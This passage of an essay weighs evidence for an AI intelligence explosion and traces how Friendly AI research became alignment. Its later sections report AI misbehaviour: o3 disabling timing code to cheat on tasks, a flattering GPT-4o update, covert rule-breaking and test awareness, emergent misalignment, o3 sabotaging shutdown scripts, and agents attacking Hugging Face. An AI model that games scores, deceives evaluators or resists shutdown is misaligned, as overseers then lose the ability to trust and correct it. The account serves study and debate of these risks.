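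The progress of chess programs looks steady partly because of the usual rating scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a straight line of ratings means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad's point about the slowest essential part is harder to answer, and much of the recent evidence concerns it.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the effects of AI would take decades to spread. They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products and reorganise their work. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Hospitals, courts and banks also have good reasons not to rely on a system until they have seen how it fails. Narayanan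 and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and did not mean that it was unimportant.

This argument is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. Progress could therefore accelerate rapidly in a few laboratories while most of the economy changes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a machine's capability gives it little power until people put it to use. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against this reply, because the agents involved were still being evaluated.

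### How much AI research machines now do

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) was written by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. It reports that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which also reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merges per day has risen roughly eightfold since 2024.

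All these figures come from a company with a stake in them, and they measure how much work machines do, not how much faster AI improves. Suppose AI researchers spent half their time programming, and a machine now did all of it instantly. They would get at most twice as much done, because the other half would take as long as before.

Tests of research ability give mixed results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models against human researchers at judging which research step to take. The best model in April 2026 beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Models also tend to beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced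 OpenAI researchers complete in hours or days.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It judges length by how long a skilled person would need. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. It later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit the best models had by then reached.

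Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but the pace has not kept increasing. The best score went from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Between September 2024 and September 2026, AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

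This is decent evidence against an explosion that had already begun by then. It is weaker evidence about the future, because companies were also adding staff and computers quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. It is impossible to tell from the index alone how much of the rise AI itself caused.

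### Is the feedback strong enough?

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has become nearly as ambiguous as "singularity". In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, others only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and Whitfill prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if nobody adds more researchers or chips.

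This is the same threshold as *k* = 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that, contrary to what Good thought, full automation isn't enough to reach it. If the difficulty of the next discovery grows faster than the machines' ability to find it, progress slows even with no humans involved. Full automation isn't strictly necessary either, because AI that does only part of the work may strengthen the feedback enough.

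They express the condition as a product of three quantities, which must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency)

Efficiency here means how little computation a company needs to train a model of given ability. It has roughly tripled every year, and research effort has grown at a similar rate, so they set the return to research at 1. At that value, effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same percentage rate. From Epoch's data, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. For AI to sustain the rate of progress by itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort per point.

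Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity over the same interval. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

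But an average can obscure a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the figure for the last 4 would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Company budgets provide a check that doesn't rely on engineers' self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that imply that an extra point on the index is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI researcher. If such copies account for only a tenth of research spending, the extra point raises total research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. By this reasoning, companies would reach the threshold only when they spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers.

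No company has published this share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low. But it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

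Chan and colleagues reach a more dramatic result for the period after full automation. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

If the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues used a return between 1.2 and 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent a point to between 8 and 13, a range that includes the estimate of 9. The two papers draw on different data, so this does not show that an explosion has begun. But the finding that the feedback is still too weak is less secure than a comparison of 9 with 15 suggests.

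### What could hold it back

A shortage of computing power is the most serious candidate for what could keep the transition gradual. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion driven purely by software is probably impossible if those tests must grow in proportion to the largest models. A million automated researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for chips. The shortage matters much less if small tests can predict what works in large models, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether they can.

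Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and smarter researchers don't automatically shorten them. Companies may be able to improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how far this can go. Data could also run short. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments.

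Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". If a process has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Making the same stage another 100 times cheaper saves less than half a million. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other stage too. They also think AI may improve quickly in fields where answers are easy to check and slowly at messier work. Progress would then be explosive in AI research and mathematics but not in most of the economy.

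Other kinds of feedback could overcome some of these limits. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automating research can offset diminishing returns because progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Both effects would probably take longer than an improvement in software, since someone has to earn the money and build the factories. If they dominate, growth might still become explosive, but it would begin more slowly, closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

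In August 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters. In May 2026, Clark gave a probability of at least 60 per cent that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). These forecasts concern different events, and Clark's could come true without an intelligence explosion if diminishing returns were steep enough.

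### Which measurements would separate the positions?

Most published figures about AI progress fit several views. The measurements below would tell them apart better.

| Measurement | Would favour a sudden transition | Would favour a gradual one |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research effort per point on Epoch's index | Above the threshold and rising | Well below the threshold, or falling |
| Progress by a company whose staff and chips stay constant | Speeds up | Slows down |
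| Computing needed to test a new idea | Stays small as models grow | Grows with the largest models |
| Time before an improvement helps to build the next model | Shrinks to days | Stays at several months |
| World output | Doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling | Doubles over four years first |

World output is the least useful of these as a warning, because it might not change until the transition was over. Most of the other figures would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra researchers helped a great deal without extra computing power, the shortage of chips would be a weaker objection. A randomised experiment would be better, but few companies would want to withhold computing power from half of their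 teams.

Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky also depends on how far the leading project gets ahead. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the best openly available models trail the best private ones by four months. A stable gap would support Hanson's position, but if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### A slow start and a later explosion

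In the growth model, a slow start is weak evidence that the transition will be gradual. After one year, capability is 1.56, 1.65 or 1.78, depending on *k*, and a 10 per cent measurement error would make these hard to tell apart. Three years later, the highest of the three no longer has a finite value. Real feedback can also begin below the threshold and cross it later, as machines take over more of the research.

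Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains how progress could pass the threshold without anyone noticing. He takes the ratio of how much an improvement in AI helps later research to how much harder further progress has become. The threshold is a ratio of 1. As with the reproduction number of an epidemic, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when the ratio is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

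If the ratio is 1.2 and a cycle lasts six months, the extra progress takes about two years to double. Observers could easily mistake that growth for the result of a larger budget. Greater spending can speed up the process, but it cannot make improvements multiply faster than the cycle allows. A company can also advance very quickly with a ratio below 1 by spending more. Burtsev therefore thinks fast progress on benchmarks is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of an explosion.

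In his model, an explosion can also happen without one company winning. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.8 from its own improvements, and gains another 0.3 from the other's through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. The transition could then be sudden for the world without giving either company a decisive lead, and stopping either one would end the acceleration.

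An acceleration that has started can also fade. As researchers approach the limits of a method, further gains become harder and the ratio falls below 1 again, unless somebody finds a better method. Nobody knows how much AI can improve before that happens, and a spurt that ended well short of superintelligence would at first look much like one that reached it.

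## Does AI safety research depend on belief in a singularity?

The people who started AI safety research expected an intelligence explosion, and nobody can yet say whether one is coming. If it never comes, their work might be pointless, or it might matter just as much for other reasons. Some well-known figures expect a singularity but don't want Friendly AI, while others want safety research even though they don't think a singularity is coming.

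### Expecting a singularity without Friendly AI

Kurzweil expects a singularity, but he doesn't rely much on designing a machine's goals for safety. In *The Singularity Is Near* he agreed with Yudkowsky that people can't contain a much smarter mind by force, and he concluded that no purely technical strategy would work. He expected AI to emerge from many separate projects and to become part of human bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He therefore thought the best preparation was to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance in existing society.

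In a 2014 essay for *TIME*, Kurzweil also cited as a precedent the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. In his view, the guidelines had worked very well for 39 years. He thought the most important protection against dangerous AI was to keep improving government and social institutions. By 2024 he was also describing several technical approaches to alignment and was cautiously optimistic about them.

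Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 but places the merging of brains with computers in the 2030s, so for some years the machines could be at least as capable as people who have not merged with them. Merging also doesn't settle which part of the combined mind sets the goals. Someone who does most of her thinking with an implant may depend on whoever made it. The Asilomar precedent is encouraging only if people can notice a problem with AI and stop the experiment, as they could with recombinant DNA.

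Goertzel also expected a singularity, but he rejected the Singularity Institute's main reason for Friendly AI. He had been its director of research, although he later wrote that OpenCog was the only research he had directed there. In a 2010 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race.

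Goertzel had not found a clear argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, so he constructed one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon stop respecting them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
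4. A hard takeoff would probably end badly unless the AI had a provably Friendly design.

He found only the first of these reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about how a hard takeoff would end, and expected experiments with early systems to help answer that question.

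Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Such a proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, and physicists might revise the laws that connect the model to a real computer. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would have to be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered closer to provably Friendly than anything the institute had published. It needed far too much computation to build.

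Goertzel was right that the institute had not shown disaster to be highly likely, but a much lower risk can still be unacceptable. If the chance of a hard takeoff is 50 per cent, and half of all hard takeoffs from unproven designs would end in extinction, the risk is 25 per cent. Goertzel gave no numbers, though he agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity. He wanted to go ahead anyway because other technologies were dangerous too and because people were dying every day. He wrote that to avoid building beneficial AGI over speculative worries was "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had used both arguments ten years earlier.

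Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGI systems, such as "artificial toddlers" and assistants for scientists, rather than rely on proof. They would study the systems' ethics by experiment and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. This plan works only if the early systems don't rapidly become far more intelligent before anyone has studied them. So far that hasn't happened, and many safety researchers now work in roughly the way he recommended.

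*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with what Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can prevent it, and that humanity is on a risky course. They shared most of the singularitarian outlook but disagreed about whether anyone had to solve Friendliness first.

### Wanting safety research without an explosion

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues for safety research without assuming an intelligence explosion. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that the field has the wrong definition of success. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and a better machine pursues it more effectively, including any part they got wrong. One of his examples was software that selects social media posts to maximize clicks. It can do this by showing people what they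 like, but also by gradually changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Researchers dispute how much this happens, but the mechanism requires neither superintelligence nor self-improvement.

Russell took Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seriously but accepted that the process might gradually lose momentum. His own argument requires only that machines become so good at pursuing objectives that mistakes in those objectives could do serious harm.

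His remedy resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 design. The machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and it should be uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behavior. He illustrated the benefit with a robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know how much she would like the hotel, and considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely.

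| What Robbie does | Expected value to Harriet |
|---|---|
| Books at once | +10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the booking and lets her switch it off | +18 |

If Robbie waits, there is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet dislikes the plan and switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she lets the plan go ahead, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Robbie therefore has a reason of its own to leave the off switch alone.

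This works because Harriet knows what she wants. If she instead made the wrong choice more than about 31 per cent of the time, whatever the hotel is worth, Robbie would serve her better by booking without asking. A much smarter machine might therefore ignore her, as it might ignore the programmers in Yudkowsky's design. That is a serious problem for Russell's proposal, but it arises whether machines become that smart in a week or in fifty years.

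"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and others, deliberately left superintelligence aside. Amodei and his colleagues thought accidents could be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion less precise. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. Its owner can't check all its work. It might experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

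Olah and Christiano, who helped write "Concrete Problems," knew the older discussion well. Olah had spoken at the last of the Singularity Institute's annual conferences in 2012, and Christiano had attended the institute's first research workshop a month later. "Concrete Problems" shows that researchers can state these problems without assuming an intelligence explosion. Given this background, however, it is weak evidence that they would have noticed the problems as early if nobody had believed in one.

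Christiano gave a further reason to study existing methods in "Prosaic AI Alignment" (2016). He argued that if developers reached AGI by scaling up techniques they already had, without discovering anything new about the nature of intelligence, safety researchers would already have the kind of system they needed to align and could test their ideas on small versions of it. He thought this scenario was plausible enough to prepare for, but did not claim it was certain.

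A year later Christiano and colleagues, including Legg and Amodei, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using a person's judgments instead of a written formula for a good backflip. The person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one about 900 times, in less than an hour. The system learned from these choices to predict which movements people would prefer, and it trained the robot to produce them. In another test, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Companies now use later versions of this method to train chatbots.

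Christiano expects a gradual transition but is not especially optimistic. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) describes a world in which people hand more and more decisions to many systems, each of which pursues something easy to measure, such as reported crime instead of actual safety. People become richer for a while but gradually lose the ability to control where society is heading. The scenario has no sudden jump and no single winner, but it is hard to reverse.

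### Which problems would remain?

The table covers five problems from Friendly AI research, with one part of the single-event assumption dropped at a time. The verdicts are judgements, and the arguments for them follow.

| Problem | If progress is gradual | If many systems compete | If people can correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goals | Remains | Remains, and competition encourages crude targets | Remains, but people can survive it |
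| Deceptive behaviour | Remains | Remains, though systems may expose each other | Remains, because people must notice a mistake first |
| Goal stability | Mostly a matter of testing each version | Remains, since competition may favour harmful goals | Largely disappears |
| Corrigibility | Remains, with more time to work on it | Remains, and owners may not want to stop their systems | Already solved, or not yet needed |
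| Whose values to serve | Remains, but institutions can share the decision | Becomes a question for each owner and for the law | Less urgent, because people can revise the answer |

Among areas of AI safety research, work on misspecified goals depends least on belief in a singularity. A training score measures what developers wrote down, and a system that gets better at raising the score may also get better at exploiting its flaws. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. Asked to speed up a program in one task, it instead disabled the timing code and found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set of tasks, and METR thought this was partly because o3 could not read the full scoring code there. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such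 behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time, so teaching a model what people want is evidently not enough to make it act accordingly.

People can still correct many mistakes of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, partly because the company had trained it on users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Competition makes such errors more likely, because ratings are easy to collect and rivals use them too, but OpenAI did not have to get the update right the first time.

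Deception is different because it hides the behaviour that needs correcting. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot only because people notice the flattery. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that training o3 not to secretly break rules or withhold information lowered its rate of doing so from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, which the researchers found explained part of the improvement, so the rate outside tests may be higher. A gradual transition gives researchers more time to find better tests. Having many systems could help if one company's model checks another's, but systems may also work together to cause harm, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

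Goal stability in its original form depends much more on the single-event assumption. The calculation that gave a machine's goals a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites assumed that nobody checked the results. If testers examined every version and caught 99 of every 100 harmful changes, the chance of survival would rise to 99 per cent without any mathematical proof. This is a good reason to think proofs about self-modification matter less if progress is slow, provided that testers are that reliable.

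A version of the problem has nevertheless appeared in ordinary training. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. A narrow change can therefore shift a model's behaviour widely, as Friendly AI researchers feared, but the developers still had the original model and could go back to it.

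For corrigibility, the table's last column comes close to assuming what has to be shown. People can correct mistakes only if the machine lets them or is too weak to stop them. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. The model o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, replied that the model had received conflicting orders. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting. Palisade later found other set-ups in which some models resisted despite explicit instructions, so ambiguity doesn't explain every case. The tests show that a drive to finish a task can be enough to make a system resist being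 stopped, as the theory predicts, and that present systems are easy to stop in practice.

The question of whose values an AI should serve changes most when many systems compete. CEV was an answer for a machine whose goals would shape everyone's future. If no machine has that power, people can choose between systems, pass laws about them and change their minds later, as they do with newspapers or banks. But the question still matters. In July 2025 Willison asked xAI's model Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and it searched for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering. xAI said the model had identified its maker and tried to match its maker's views. The company then changed the model's instructions. Nobody seems to have decided that Grok should defer to Musk, and a system that hundreds of millions of people consulted could do a lot of harm in this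 way even if it didn't control everyone's future.

If progress is gradual, several systems compete, and people can reverse any mistake, then all five problems become something like product safety problems, which are important but don't threaten civilisation. The speed of progress and the competition between systems affect which methods researchers should use, but the claim that these problems deserve exceptional priority depends mainly on the possibility that some mistakes will be permanent. A person can believe that some mistakes could be permanent without expecting a singularity, as Christiano's gradual scenario shows.

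### How the institutions separated

For several years the Singularity Institute promoted both ideas at the same conference. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, and the institute held it every year until 2012. The speakers ranged from Vinge and Hanson to the psychologist Steven Pinker and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. In 2010 they included Legg and Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind that year. An audience could easily conclude that Kurzweil's curves and Yudkowsky's design problem belonged to one theory.

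The institute began turning to mathematics before it gave up the conference. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic and probability with four participants, whom MIRI (2013) listed as Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Muehlhauser then declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them.

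According to the same newsletter, Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, had acquired the Summit. The agreement required the institute to change its name. In January 2013 MIRI (2013) explained that the two organisations wanted to avoid brand confusion, and that it had chosen the new name after market research. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation, had taken over the rationality courses, leaving the institute with only research. In February a new website reflected what MIRI (2013) called a shift away from "movement-building".

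The renaming is therefore poor evidence that the institute had stopped believing in an intelligence explosion. It had a contractual reason to drop the word "Singularity" and a practical reason to welcome the change, and it said its mission remained the same. Some supporters were relieved for other reasons. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* thought the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions.

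### From Friendly AI to alignment

Bostrom made a similar choice in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these arguments to a wide audience. He wrote that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations", so he used "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead. He kept most of the arguments, including the argument that a fast takeoff was likely and might give one project control of the future.

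In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book and related works, Goertzel (2015) found that nearly all the book's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at about the same time. He thought Yudkowsky simply stated them more bluntly. Goertzel was a critic of both men, but his comparison seems fair, since Bostrom's book differs from Yudkowsky's writing much more in vocabulary than in premises.

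"Alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" at about the same time. Russell popularised the phrase "value alignment" from 2014, and MIRI's research agenda that year was originally called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Soares and Fallenstein later changed "Superintelligence" in the title to "Machine Intelligence". They republished the agenda in 2017 in a collection called *The Technological Singularity*, so the word "singularity" had not disappeared completely. MIRI once described its mission as developing formal tools for "general-purpose AI systems", according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That wording leaves out the smarter-than-human minds mentioned in the 2013 statement. But MIRI's 2024 campaign for a shutdown was openly about superintelligence, so the milder language doesn't seem to reflect a lasting change of view.

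The change was greater outside MIRI. In 2018 Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Under this definition an AI that helps a dictator can be aligned, though Yudkowsky would never have called it Friendly. Christiano knew this and wanted to separate one tractable problem from the question of what people ought to want. His definition suits a world with many AI systems and many owners, and it relies more on politics to protect humanity.

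The field grew mostly by attracting people who had not started from the idea of a singularity. Someone who trains chatbots to be honest and someone who expects a machine to seize the world within days can both say they work on "alignment". The new name made it easier for them to cooperate, but it also made their disagreements harder to see, much as the word "singularity" had obscured the differences between Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

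### Superintelligence becomes an official word

Companies had meanwhile begun to use "superintelligence" as a selling point. Meta founded Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft formed a team for "humanist superintelligence" that November. Both companies promised products that would help ordinary people rather than a single machine that would determine the future.

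In the United States the word then entered politics with two incompatible meanings. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), by which they meant one particular kind of AI. Six days later President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes that law, which includes any machine-based system that can make predictions or recommendations for objectives set by humans. That would probably include a spam filter, and a ban that used this definition would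 outlaw nearly the whole industry.

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already noted that Trump was applying an existing technical term to AI in general. The order has little legal force outside the government. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on companies, though it did require officials to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), 53 per cent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence".

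On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check these controls, an independent outsider would assess them, and a board committee would oversee the process and make sure any problems were fixed. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

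These are sensible precautions for systems that fail in ways people can detect and repair. If a machine could escape correction after one mistake, they would help only if auditors found the fault before anyone switched the machine on or let it act freely. The Accord doesn't address that case, although it has "Super Intelligence" in the title. Trump's remarks that day were closer to the single-event assumption. Speaking of competition with China, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He was apparently talking about which country would win, not about Yudkowsky's worry that the machine would.

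## Has singularity thinking misdirected attention and money?

By 2026, an idea that enthusiasts had once discussed on mailing lists appeared in the names of company departments, a proposed law and a White House accord. Many critics regret that influence, but their complaints need different kinds of evidence. If belief in a singularity is a religion, people may have accepted it without good grounds. If it draws attention from the harm AI already does, it could be damaging even if it is true. People who feared superintelligence may also have helped start the companies now trying to build it.

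### Is it a religion?

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the best-known comparison between singularity thinking and apocalyptic religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), mostly with Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in mind. In Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, believers feel trapped in a world divided between good and evil, and expect a new world where they will live forever in glorified bodies. Geraci found much the same story in predictions that people will leave their decaying bodies and move their minds into computers. He thought such promises had practical effects, including on government research funding.

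Much of this fits the Singularitarian Principles. Yudkowsky wrote there that most people "live lives of quiet desperation", and he hoped for life "without bound, without end". He listed evils from child abuse to old age and said he was working to end them all permanently. He said this work had freed him from the guilt of living comfortably while others suffer. He thought people who imagine a far superior mind start to reshape themselves in its image. He also said he might be a fanatic, but promised not to be a stupid one.

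But he also tried to keep religion out. He wrote that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. He said anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". He was strict about this because he expected "a lot of loonies" if the movement went public. He wrote that the Principles were not articles of faith, and that neither he nor Vinge nor the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians. Unlike most prophets, he did not guarantee a happy ending, accepting that Apotheosis "may be unattainable" and that his hope of ending the world's suffering could "never be a promise".

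The ban on mysticism only partly answers Geraci's comparison, because a person can hope for something very like heaven and expect engineers to build it. But the resemblance doesn't show whether the prediction is true. A prediction that an asteroid will soon destroy most of the world is also apocalyptic, and astronomers can check it by calculating the asteroid's orbit.

The resemblance does weaken the evidence provided by many people sincerely believing the prediction. Suppose you give an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance, and then learn that a committed movement expects one. If such a movement would form 80 per cent of the time when the prediction is true and 8 per cent of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise to 53 per cent. But a promise of endless life attracts people whether or not it is true. If the movement would form 60 per cent of the time even when the prediction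 is false, your estimate should rise only to 13 per cent. The resemblance does not weaken the evidence from measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

"Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic" (2012), by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, is a more precise attack because it concerns the grounds for the belief. A fideist believes on faith, without sufficient argument or evidence. The paper compares the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, which are also momentous, unseen and distant in time. It finds no convincing argument for the singularity, either from pure reason or from evidence. It concludes that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, not that the singularity won't happen.

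This complaint was fair in 2012 when aimed at anyone who felt certain of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument for an explosion, for example, needs a premise about how quickly machines would improve each other, and hardly any data existed on that. The complaint was weaker against people who thought an explosion was possible and wanted to prepare for it, since preparing for a risk doesn't require proof that it will happen, any more than buying fire insurance does. Researchers can now estimate how much AI contributes to its own development, though the estimates don't settle whether an explosion will occur.

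The charge remains popular. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The article also called the risk "purely hypothetical", but people have to assess the risk of any unprecedented disaster before it happens.

A better test of a movement's dogmatism is how its members respond to being wrong. Yudkowsky gave up the belief that a superintelligence would naturally be good, and later published a detailed account of his mistake. But he kept expecting a decisive event after the nanotechnological deadline that had made it so urgent failed to arrive.

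### An ideology and its ancestry

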